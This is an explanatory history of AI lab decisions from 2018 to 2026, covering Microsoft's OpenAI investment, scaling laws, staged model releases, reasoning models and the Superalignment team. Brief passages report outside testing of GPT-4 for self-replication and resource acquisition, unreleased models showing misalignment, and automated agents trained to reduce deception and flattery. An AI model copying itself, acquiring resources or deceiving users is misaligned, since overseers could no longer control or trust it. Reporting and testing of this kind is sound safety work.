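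By January 2018 several of Microsoft's senior technical staff had written down their doubts about OpenAI. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI the year before and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had proposed a joint project on extending human intellect and sensed little interest. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a source of interchangeable chips. Windows Central reports that Altman offered a gaming partnership with Xbox and access to OpenAI's technology, but Scott told Nadella he wasn't sure what Microsoft would get in return. Still, Scott worried that OpenAI might switch to Amazon and disparage Microsoft as it left.

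Eighteen months later Scott had changed his mind. On 12 June 2019 he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, to say that he had been "highly dismissive" when the AI labs were competing at games, and that this had been a mistake. He took them more seriously once they applied the same infrastructure to language. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) reproduces the email with heavy redactions.

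Scott's main evidence was that Microsoft's engineers had needed about six months to reproduce the larger, 340-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model Google had published, because their computing infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that and was using such models to improve its search engine. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained why he wanted to do the deal.

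Scott and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, then asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion. According to GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony at the 2026 trial, they argued in a memo that building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky, and that Microsoft needed a customer whose demands would show it what infrastructure to build. The board approved, and the companies announced the investment in July 2019.

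Gates had opposed the deal. Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI, and recalled in a February 2026 interview that Gates had expected him to waste the money (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hao reports that OpenAI staff flew to Seattle in April 2019 to show Gates an enlarged GPT-2, after earlier demonstrations with games and a robotic hand had failed to interest him, and that his opposition eased just enough for the deal to proceed. Both accounts could be right if Gates objected before the demonstration, or if he stopped resisting without being convinced.

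Nadella also testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. The documents from 2019 mostly support a motive for the investment that didn't depend on this forecast. In the unredacted parts of the email, Scott writes about Google's lead and Microsoft's weak infrastructure and makes no prediction about OpenAI's next model, though he may have made one in the redacted parts. The board memo's case for a demanding customer would have held even if GPT-3 had disappointed, because Microsoft would still have learned how to build large AI clusters. Microsoft could therefore fund OpenAI's work without settling the dispute about scaling.

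### Why Google and DeepMind did not do it first

Google had invented the transformer and had plenty of computing power. Its researchers had also trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, before GPT-3 appeared. Former insiders have offered several explanations for why neither Google nor DeepMind trained a model on GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did.

David Luan, who worked at OpenAI and later helped lead Google's language-model work, compared the two companies on the podcast *Latent Space* in 2024. He said that Google Brain, Google's main AI lab, gave each researcher credits to spend on chips. Even a researcher who was sure that scaling would work had to persuade some twenty colleagues, who might doubt it, to give up their own work so that he or she could train a giant model. OpenAI, by contrast, could concentrate its chips on a few big projects.

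DeepMind needs a different explanation, because it did run large projects. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites estimates that GPT-3 took only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former DeepMind employee blames the lack of a target. Researchers could judge a Go program by whether it won, but nobody knew how long a language model would have to train before it counted as a success. The employee adds that DeepMind valued papers in elite journals, where reviewers tend to dismiss engineering as unoriginal, and that OpenAI was more willing to take risks because it still had to prove itself.

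Branwen's explanation in 2020 was simpler. He thought that neither lab believed in the scaling hypothesis and that Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea.

The labs' responses to GPT-3 help separate these explanations. If disbelief was the main obstacle, strong new evidence should have removed it. At DeepMind it apparently did, since Hao reports that the lab decided to put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. The explanation about targets fits too, because DeepMind now had a model to beat. Branwen had predicted that few organisations would change their research philosophies, but DeepMind did, and built Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

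According to Hao, Dean urged his division at Google to pool its computing power for one giant model after GPT-3, but the company's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. If that is right, even a senior supporter of scaling couldn't get Google's chips pooled, which supports Luan's view that the way Google divided compute mattered as much as what people thought about scaling. Google's researchers could still assemble fairly large training runs under the old system, as they did for T5.

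Most of this testimony is weak. Luan and the former DeepMind employee spoke with hindsight, and Hao wrote even later. Luan had also worked at OpenAI, which trained GPT-3. Branwen gave his explanation within months of GPT-3, but had no access to Google or DeepMind. Nobody has published a record of either lab considering and turning down a proposal for a GPT-3-sized model before 2020, so it is hard to tell whether managers rejected the idea or never had to decide.

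### The correction of 2022

DeepMind's new interest in language models led it to find a flaw in OpenAI's advice. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using extra compute mostly to make models bigger, and developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used the same number for Gopher.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to check this. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. With ten times the compute, the old advice was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. The DeepMind team found that model size and text should each grow by about 3.2 times.

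The team traced the error partly to the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. Developers usually lower it during training, and models do best when it reaches its lowest point at the end. The OpenAI researchers had used the same schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. Short runs therefore looked less effective than they would have been with their own schedules, which helped bias the result towards larger models. Many of OpenAI's test models were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend curves slightly at larger sizes.

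To test the new advice, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat all three larger models across a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, more than 7 points above Gopher, and it was cheaper to run. With the compute it used for GPT-3, OpenAI could have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens of text, matching Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.

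The exact ratio of parameters to training data is less certain than the broader finding that models should be smaller and trained on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, and the third suggested only 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate that third method, challenged its confidence intervals.

In their paper, OpenAI's researchers cited 2017 work by Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu, which found that data should grow faster than model size, and noted that their own result pointed the other way. This disagreement over how to divide compute between model size and data was in print before GPT-3, but it got far less attention than the argument over whether scaling would work at all. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice got less from their compute than they could have, which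 made scaling look less effective than it was.

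## 2019 to 2023: release decisions before written rules

The major developers had no safety frameworks before the second half of 2023, so nobody had written down how likely or serious a predicted harm had to be to stop a release. Executives and staff decided case by case whether to let the public use a large model after training it.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, acknowledge that the company was unsure how to characterise these risks. Over the nine months after the announcement, OpenAI released the other three versions in order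 of size, looking for harm from each before releasing the next.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | How often readers found its fake news credible |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | About 66% |
| August | 774 million | About 75% |
| November | 1.5 billion | About 75% |

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, two researchers at Cornell University, obtained these figures by having each model continue a New York Times article 20 times and showing readers the three or four most readable results. Readers found the real articles about as credible as the output of the two largest models. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the largest model again did only slightly better than the second largest. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released by August therefore already had much of the full model's ability to fool readers.

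OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. A simpler detector was 88% accurate on the smallest model's text but only 74% accurate on the largest's, compared with 50% for guessing. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist material and found that it could write text consistent with the ideology. So GPT-2 had some of the abilities OpenAI had feared.

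OpenAI's staff also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, to see whether anyone was using those abilities. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage. The talk had declined by May, and the people involved showed little technical skill. OpenAI released the full model in November, citing minimal evidence of misuse and the useful applications people had built.

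The forums would have shown little sign of misuse whether OpenAI's fear was mistaken or its caution had worked. However, students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one. If OpenAI's caution had been preventing misuse, some should have appeared once people could use the students' model instead. OpenAI saw none, which suggests that it had overestimated the danger from amateurs. But the test was short, and OpenAI could not observe the skilled, well-funded groups that it considered most likely to misuse GPT-2. It knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

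Solaiman and colleagues conceded that determined people could replicate whatever OpenAI withheld, so withholding it could at best delay them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI used the nine months to build detectors and study readers. Stability AI also tried a staged release with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the model leaked 12 days after the first hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

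It is unclear who at OpenAI made the final decision. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, credits the policy team under Jack Clark, though the blogger had earlier credited Dario Amodei, whose research team built the model. Clark also co-wrote OpenAI's report, so at least one of the people who had predicted misuse helped judge whether it had happened. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

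### Google's chatbots

At Google, YouTube engineer Daniel De Freitas started a chatbot called Meena as a side project around 2018. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, joined him later. They told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would revolutionise how people searched the internet and used computers. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Fox Business article that relies heavily on unnamed insiders, reports that they asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, then to build it into Google's voice assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. Google experimented with it in the assistant, but executives refused to release it.

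Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said leaders turned down even a limited release like OpenAI's because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. One of the seven principles Google adopted in 2018 was that AI tools should be "built and tested for safety", which does not specify how safe they must be. Some employees remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. Executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue.

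Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company fired her in late 2020 after she refused its request to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and complained to colleagues about the request. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough.

In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, showed a conference two prerecorded conversations with the chatbot, by then renamed LaMDA, in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay but would not promise a public release. They left late that year and founded Character, a chatbot company. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy. Google later fired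 him and said his concerns had no merit.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and on 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology. Google said that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if Bard wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots. Google had made LaMDA more accurate over the years, but tools built on it still made up restaurants. Google now had much more to lose by waiting, although embarrassing answers had probably become only a little less likely.

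De Freitas and Shazeer were right that people wanted chatbots, but Google's executives were also right to worry about errors. Google's and Microsoft's chatbot previews in February 2023 both contained factual mistakes, and Microsoft limited the length of chats after its chatbot gave some users disturbing replies.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, denies that Google was being careful. He said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that Google's leaders "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models". Suleyman is hardly neutral, since he later became head of AI at Microsoft. While there, he described LaMDA as "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro. The timing of Google's reversal fits his explanation, because a rival's launch did not make LaMDA any safer. But a cautious company might also have changed course,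 since withholding a chatbot protects fewer people once they can use a rival's.

### Claude is held back and ChatGPT goes out

Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. By the summer of 2022 the company had about 50 staff and a chatbot, Claude, that was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, Amodei himself decided not to release it. He wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so Anthropic kept testing Claude internally.

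Anthropic and its employees have also given other reasons for not releasing Claude sooner. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the month Claude launched, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research. Employees feared misuse, according to *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*. These reasons are compatible, but Amodei's statements about a race came later, when it was already clear that one had happened. *Core views on AI safety* gives his statements some support, since Anthropic wrote there that it generally kept capabilities research private to avoid speeding up progress, and that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap with publicly available models was smaller.

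OpenAI's staff had low expectations of ChatGPT. Liam Fedus, a researcher there, said in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that it "couldn't even do arithmetic". Greg Brockman said in a Forbes interview, quoted by Willison (2025), that none of them had been "that enamored by it". Mark Chen recalled on the OpenAI Podcast that there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch at all. Forbes attributed the decisions about the chatbot in autumn 2022 to "Altman and company".

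The company announced ChatGPT in a blog post and a single tweet from Altman. According to a press account reproduced by Willison (2023), many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched. They therefore had little opportunity to object. Other employees, who knew the model's weaknesses well, bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days, at least ten times that number.

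Amodei had feared that releasing Claude would set off a race, but holding it back did not prevent one, because ChatGPT set it off instead. He told a podcast in 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months", NDTV reports, which fits the roughly three months between his decision and ChatGPT's launch. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimates that the decision likely cost the company billions of dollars, but adds that many people in AI safety took it as proof of Anthropic's commitment. Amodei told him he suspected the decision had been right, though "not totally clear-cut".

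The delay gained even those few months only if Claude's existence did not make OpenAI move faster. According to Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos*, a summary of a press article, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out partly because of rumours about Anthropic's chatbot. If this second-hand account is right, Anthropic helped start the race even though it had not released anything.

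### Predicting GPT-4 from small models

By then OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-4. It could not afford to tune the settings by trial and error on a training run of that size, so it developed methods that behaved predictably as models grew and used small models to forecast the large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula for the loss as

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and OpenAI estimated a, b and c from the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the floor on loss. Kaplan and colleagues' original formula left it out, and OpenAI followed a later version by Henighan and colleagues that includes it.

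A made-up example shows why the floor matters. Suppose the true curve is 0.2 × C^−0.1 + 0.7, where C is compute as a multiple of GPT-4's and 0.7 is the floor.

| Compute relative to GPT-4 | Loss on the true curve |
|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 1.33 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

A forecaster who fitted a power law with no floor to the two small models would predict a loss of 0.80 for GPT-4 and expect a better model than the company would get.

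Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI's staff predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. They based the prediction on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and did not look at partial results from the run. OpenAI published a chart in which GPT-4 falls very close to the predicted curve, but gave no figure for the error.

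Loss is hard to interpret, so OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. Its formula was

−mean(log(pass rate)) = α × C^−k

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, the mean is over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems a lot of weight. A model that solves one problem 80% of the time and another 5% of the time has a geometric mean pass rate of 20%, well below the ordinary average of 42.5%. If k were 0.2, a thousand times more compute would divide the left-hand side by about four, which would raise a geometric mean pass rate of 13.5% to about 60%.

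OpenAI staff recorded these predictions before training finished, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one they charted, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

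The formula works only for problems that every small model can solve at least once, given enough attempts, so it cannot forecast abilities that the small models lack entirely. Those are often the abilities a safety team most wants to know about. OpenAI did not describe any advance prediction for the bar exam, where GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

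The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed the decline on this task, so a forecast based on smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction. Multiple-choice tests also remained hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this to the probability that models give to the wrong options. A model can give more probability to the right answer than before and still choose a wrong one, if the wrong one's probability grows faster.

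OpenAI relied on testing to assess one of the most worrying abilities GPT-4 might have, copying itself to new computers and acquiring resources without help. It gave the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, early access to the model. The group found GPT-4 ineffective at this, but could not train it further for the task and never had the final version, which was better in some relevant ways. OpenAI wrote that the group would need to test the final version and do its own training before anyone could make a reliable judgement about the launched model, but it released GPT-4 without this work.

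### The forecasters' advice on delay

OpenAI worried that GPT-4 would intensify competition, lowering safety standards and speeding up AI development. It called this "acceleration risk" and recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to estimate it. OpenAI asked them how the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's.

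OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra six-month delay. It said in the system card that it had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because of the same worry. During those six months it had also launched ChatGPT, which set off the race. OpenAI responded to the advice on publicity by saying that recent launches had shown that a quiet announcement can achieve little when a product offers the public something new. ChatGPT's launch supports this but has no bearing on the advice to wait. OpenAI never said why it rejected the further delay. It called its forecasting methods experimental and described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

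These forecasters had proven records, unlike Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, and OpenAI understood their advice well enough to publish it. The company could have believed them and still had a reason to go ahead, because a delay would have reduced its sales and its lead, while the benefits of a slower race would have gone mostly to other people.

OpenAI did not wait the six months, so nobody can test the forecasters' prediction that a delay would reduce acceleration. By March 2023 Google had announced Bard and Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, so a delay might have reduced acceleration less than it would have a year earlier. The system card does not estimate how large a reduction the forecasters expected, or name the person who set the launch date.

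## 2021 to 2025: bets on reasoning models and automated safety research

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from small models, but it had no similar way to forecast a capability that nobody had yet trained. Over the next few years it bet on two such capabilities, and its staff disagreed about both. The first was reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. The second was an automated researcher that would help make later models safe. At Meta, the best-known scientist thought language models were a dead end, while the chief executive was spending billions of dollars on them.

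### How a model learns to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. By 2022 researchers knew that they could get an ordinary language model to do this just by prompting it. They could also have the model answer a question many times and take the most common answer. The Stanford course CS224R (2026) gives the example of Google's Minerva, whose score on a set of maths problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% this way. But the gains flattened out before 100 answers, so there was little point in spending more compute on the technique.

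OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought. It has not published its full method, and some outsiders guessed that its model searched through a tree of possible steps, as Go programs do. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued that large-scale reinforcement learning could explain the results without such a search.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a method of this kind in January 2025. Its R1-Zero model produced 16 answers to each question, and a program marked them right or wrong. Training then made the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, by an amount that depended on

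A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four answers are right, each of them gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time.

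| Chance that any one answer is right | Chance that at least one of 16 is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, made a similar point in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it, and that extra thinking would have done almost nothing for GPT-2. Anyone who had tried extra thinking on GPT-2 would have had good evidence that it failed, but would have been wrong to conclude that it would also fail on GPT-4.

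R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training as its accuracy rose. The training method suits problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, such as Sudoku puzzles. It was less clear how much the method would help with other kinds of problems.

### Who believed in it at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was an early believer in reasoning models. Latent Space mentions an unconfirmed account that he started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to explore giving models more compute when they answer. Brown, another leading advocate of the idea, had built champion poker programs that played much better when they had longer to think. The two agreed that pretraining alone would become unaffordable before it led to superintelligence, but Brown expected reasoning to take a long time to work out, while Sutskever thought it might not be that hard. Brown's expectation proved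 too pessimistic, and Iwasawa (2025), in *OpenAIを揺るがしたreasoningモデル開発の裏側*, quotes him admitting that he was wrong.

Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team that taught models to solve high-school competition problems, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*. After advances in 2023, the company set up another team under the researcher Daniel Selsam, and that team's work contributed to the first reasoning model, o1. Sutskever, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki were among the project's leaders.

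Some of the people who built o1 had doubted it would work. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast from shortly after the launch, Lightman said he had started with less conviction than Brown. Akkaya had expected robotics to be the way forward and said the reasoning approach was not obvious to her "for the longest time". Chen recalled that other colleagues saw little reason to take compute from pretraining while it was still working.

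Lightman changed his mind when a model trained with the new method beat every specialised maths system his team had built. He also read its chains of thought, where it would write that something was wrong when it got stuck, then go back and look for another route. He had not expected this "backtracking" from a model that only predicts the next token. Brown said he became more convinced around the same time. Neither gave a date, but Reuters reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve grade-school maths problems and that this had made researchers optimistic.

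The project probably got most of its compute because of the maths result, though the chief scientist's support also helped. Lightman said that OpenAI pursues an idea when "the trends start to line up", and TechCrunch reports that o1 needed a lot of staff and processors. But Brown said that the company's leaders had kept investing through earlier setbacks because they were convinced that something in this direction had to work. They seem to have funded exploration on the basis of a forecast, and a large training effort once they had a result. That was more cautious than committing 10,000 chips to GPT-3.

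The result did not persuade everyone at OpenAI. Brown told Latent Space about a colleague who left for a rival lab after OpenAI had made the discovery but before it announced o1. The colleague had seen the work, known internally as Strawberry, and thought OpenAI was making too much of it. Brown said the rival lab changed its whole research agenda to follow when o1 came out. He doesn't name the colleague or the lab, so readers can't check the story with them.

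### o1 and the argument over pretraining

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024. Metz (2024) reported that it spent more time computing an answer than earlier models and still lacked some of ChatGPT's features, such as web browsing. OpenAI said GPT-4o, its main model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US maths olympiad, and the full version of o1, not yet released, solved 74%. It also published charts in which accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. After that, few people at the leading labs disputed that the method worked on maths and code.

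A dispute about pretraining broke out two months later. The Information reported that some OpenAI employees who had tested Orion, the company's next large pretrained model, thought it improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left to found a rival company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman wrote on social media that "there is no wall". He and Sutskever could both have been right, since o1 showed that models could keep improving even if pretraining had slowed.

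OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company reported that it scored 37% on the olympiad exam, well above GPT-4o, but that o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87%. GPT-4.5 was a clear advance over earlier pretrained models but a disappointment compared with existing reasoning models.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier numbered GPT models had each used more than the one before. Epoch argued that extra compute brought better returns in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, and that OpenAI could apply it sooner to a smaller model. It expected GPT-6 to resume the growth. OpenAI does not publish its training compute, so the estimate rests on indirect evidence. If the estimate is right, it shows that reinforcement learning was the better use of extra compute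 in 2025. It is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working, because a company with two good ways to use compute will still prefer the better one. Pachocki's figures show that loss on OpenAI's code kept falling after GPT-4, which suggests that pretraining still worked.

The bet on reasoning models has since produced strong results. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that the time models spend reasoning increased a thousandfold in about a year, from a tenth of a minute to around a hundred minutes.

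This success has made capability harder to forecast in one respect. In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argued that a single benchmark score is misleading when performance depends so much on how long a model thinks. He proposed plotting performance against compute and updating safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. A safety team that finds a model below a threshold after ten minutes of thinking may find it above the threshold after ten hours.

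Executives also have less evidence to guide them when they decide how much more to spend on reinforcement learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, complained that people use the prestige of pretraining's scaling laws to justify bullish predictions about reinforcement learning, although it has no well-fitted public trend of its own. He also argued that the labs' spending conflicts with their forecasts. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, he said, labs would have little need to pay experts to build training exercises in Excel and web browsing. The labs could answer that training a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it, which he partly concedes.

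### LeCun and Zuckerberg

Yann LeCun founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013 and was the company's chief AI scientist. He said for years that large language models would not reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments was mathematical. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course and that the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then

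P = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 37% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% at 10,000. By this calculation, a model that thinks for longer should almost always make an error.

Reasoning models get better with longer thinking because they can sometimes recover from mistakes. The backtracking that convinced Lightman contradicts the formula's assumption that they can't. But o1 did not affect LeCun's other arguments. He thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that AI must learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next.

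For years Meta pursued both LeCun's ideas, in his lab, and language models, in a separate group that built Llama. In April 2025 Llama 4 disappointed developers, and Mark Zuckerberg responded by investing much more in language models. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data. It hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun began reporting to him. Meta also offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million, on top of its spending on data centres.

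LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company based on his own approach. Two months later, he told the Financial Times that language models were a dead end for superintelligence and that some people at Meta would have preferred him not to say so.

Zuckerberg conceded in July 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers, had advanced more slowly than he expected. The delay counts against his timetable but does little to support LeCun, whose forecast holds only if progress stops short of human-level intelligence. LeCun never gave a date by which this would be clear, so the evidence so far can't settle whether he is right. Zuckerberg could also have thought LeCun might well be right and still spent the money, since Meta stood to lose far more by missing out on successful language models than by wasting some of the investment.

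### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The company thought that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade, and that people would be unable to supervise it unaided. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then run it on a great deal of compute. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and said it was dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured to date.

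The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI kept buying more. If the company's compute doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. OpenAI also set no schedule, so it could give the team very little in the first year without technically breaking the promise.

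Fortune's unnamed sources said in 2024 that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI told US senators that summer that the promise "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The original announcement gives this reading some support. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI did not tell the senators how much compute all those teams had received.

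Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team, which it had announced less than a year earlier. Leike then joined Anthropic to work on similar problems.

The outcomes of the two bets show that it is much easier to get compute for work that has produced results than for work based on a prediction. The reasoning team could show its leaders a rising maths score, while the Superalignment team was preparing for systems that did not exist, and its success would mean only that a disaster did not happen. According to thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in August 2026 that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. By then he no longer had to rely on forecasts, because OpenAI's unreleased models were showing what he called "various degrees of misalignment".

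### Anthropic's automated researchers

By 2026, researchers were able to test whether AI could do any of the work that OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned to give it. Anthropic had AI agents study how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a problem that team had studied, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) followed in August with a broader test, covering ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering agreement with users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and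 the agent tried again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. This stops a method from scoring well by improving on only one benchmark.

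The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two runs that used the complete set-up to reduce flattering agreement, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on every one. The comparison flatters the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. People had up to eight hours to write a proposal and no chance to revise it after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers read it as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods cheaply, and people refine the best ones. (An agent cost about $4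 an hour and a human researcher $150.)

The check on side effects was also crude. A method failed only if it clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and the test had so few questions that a drop as large as 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

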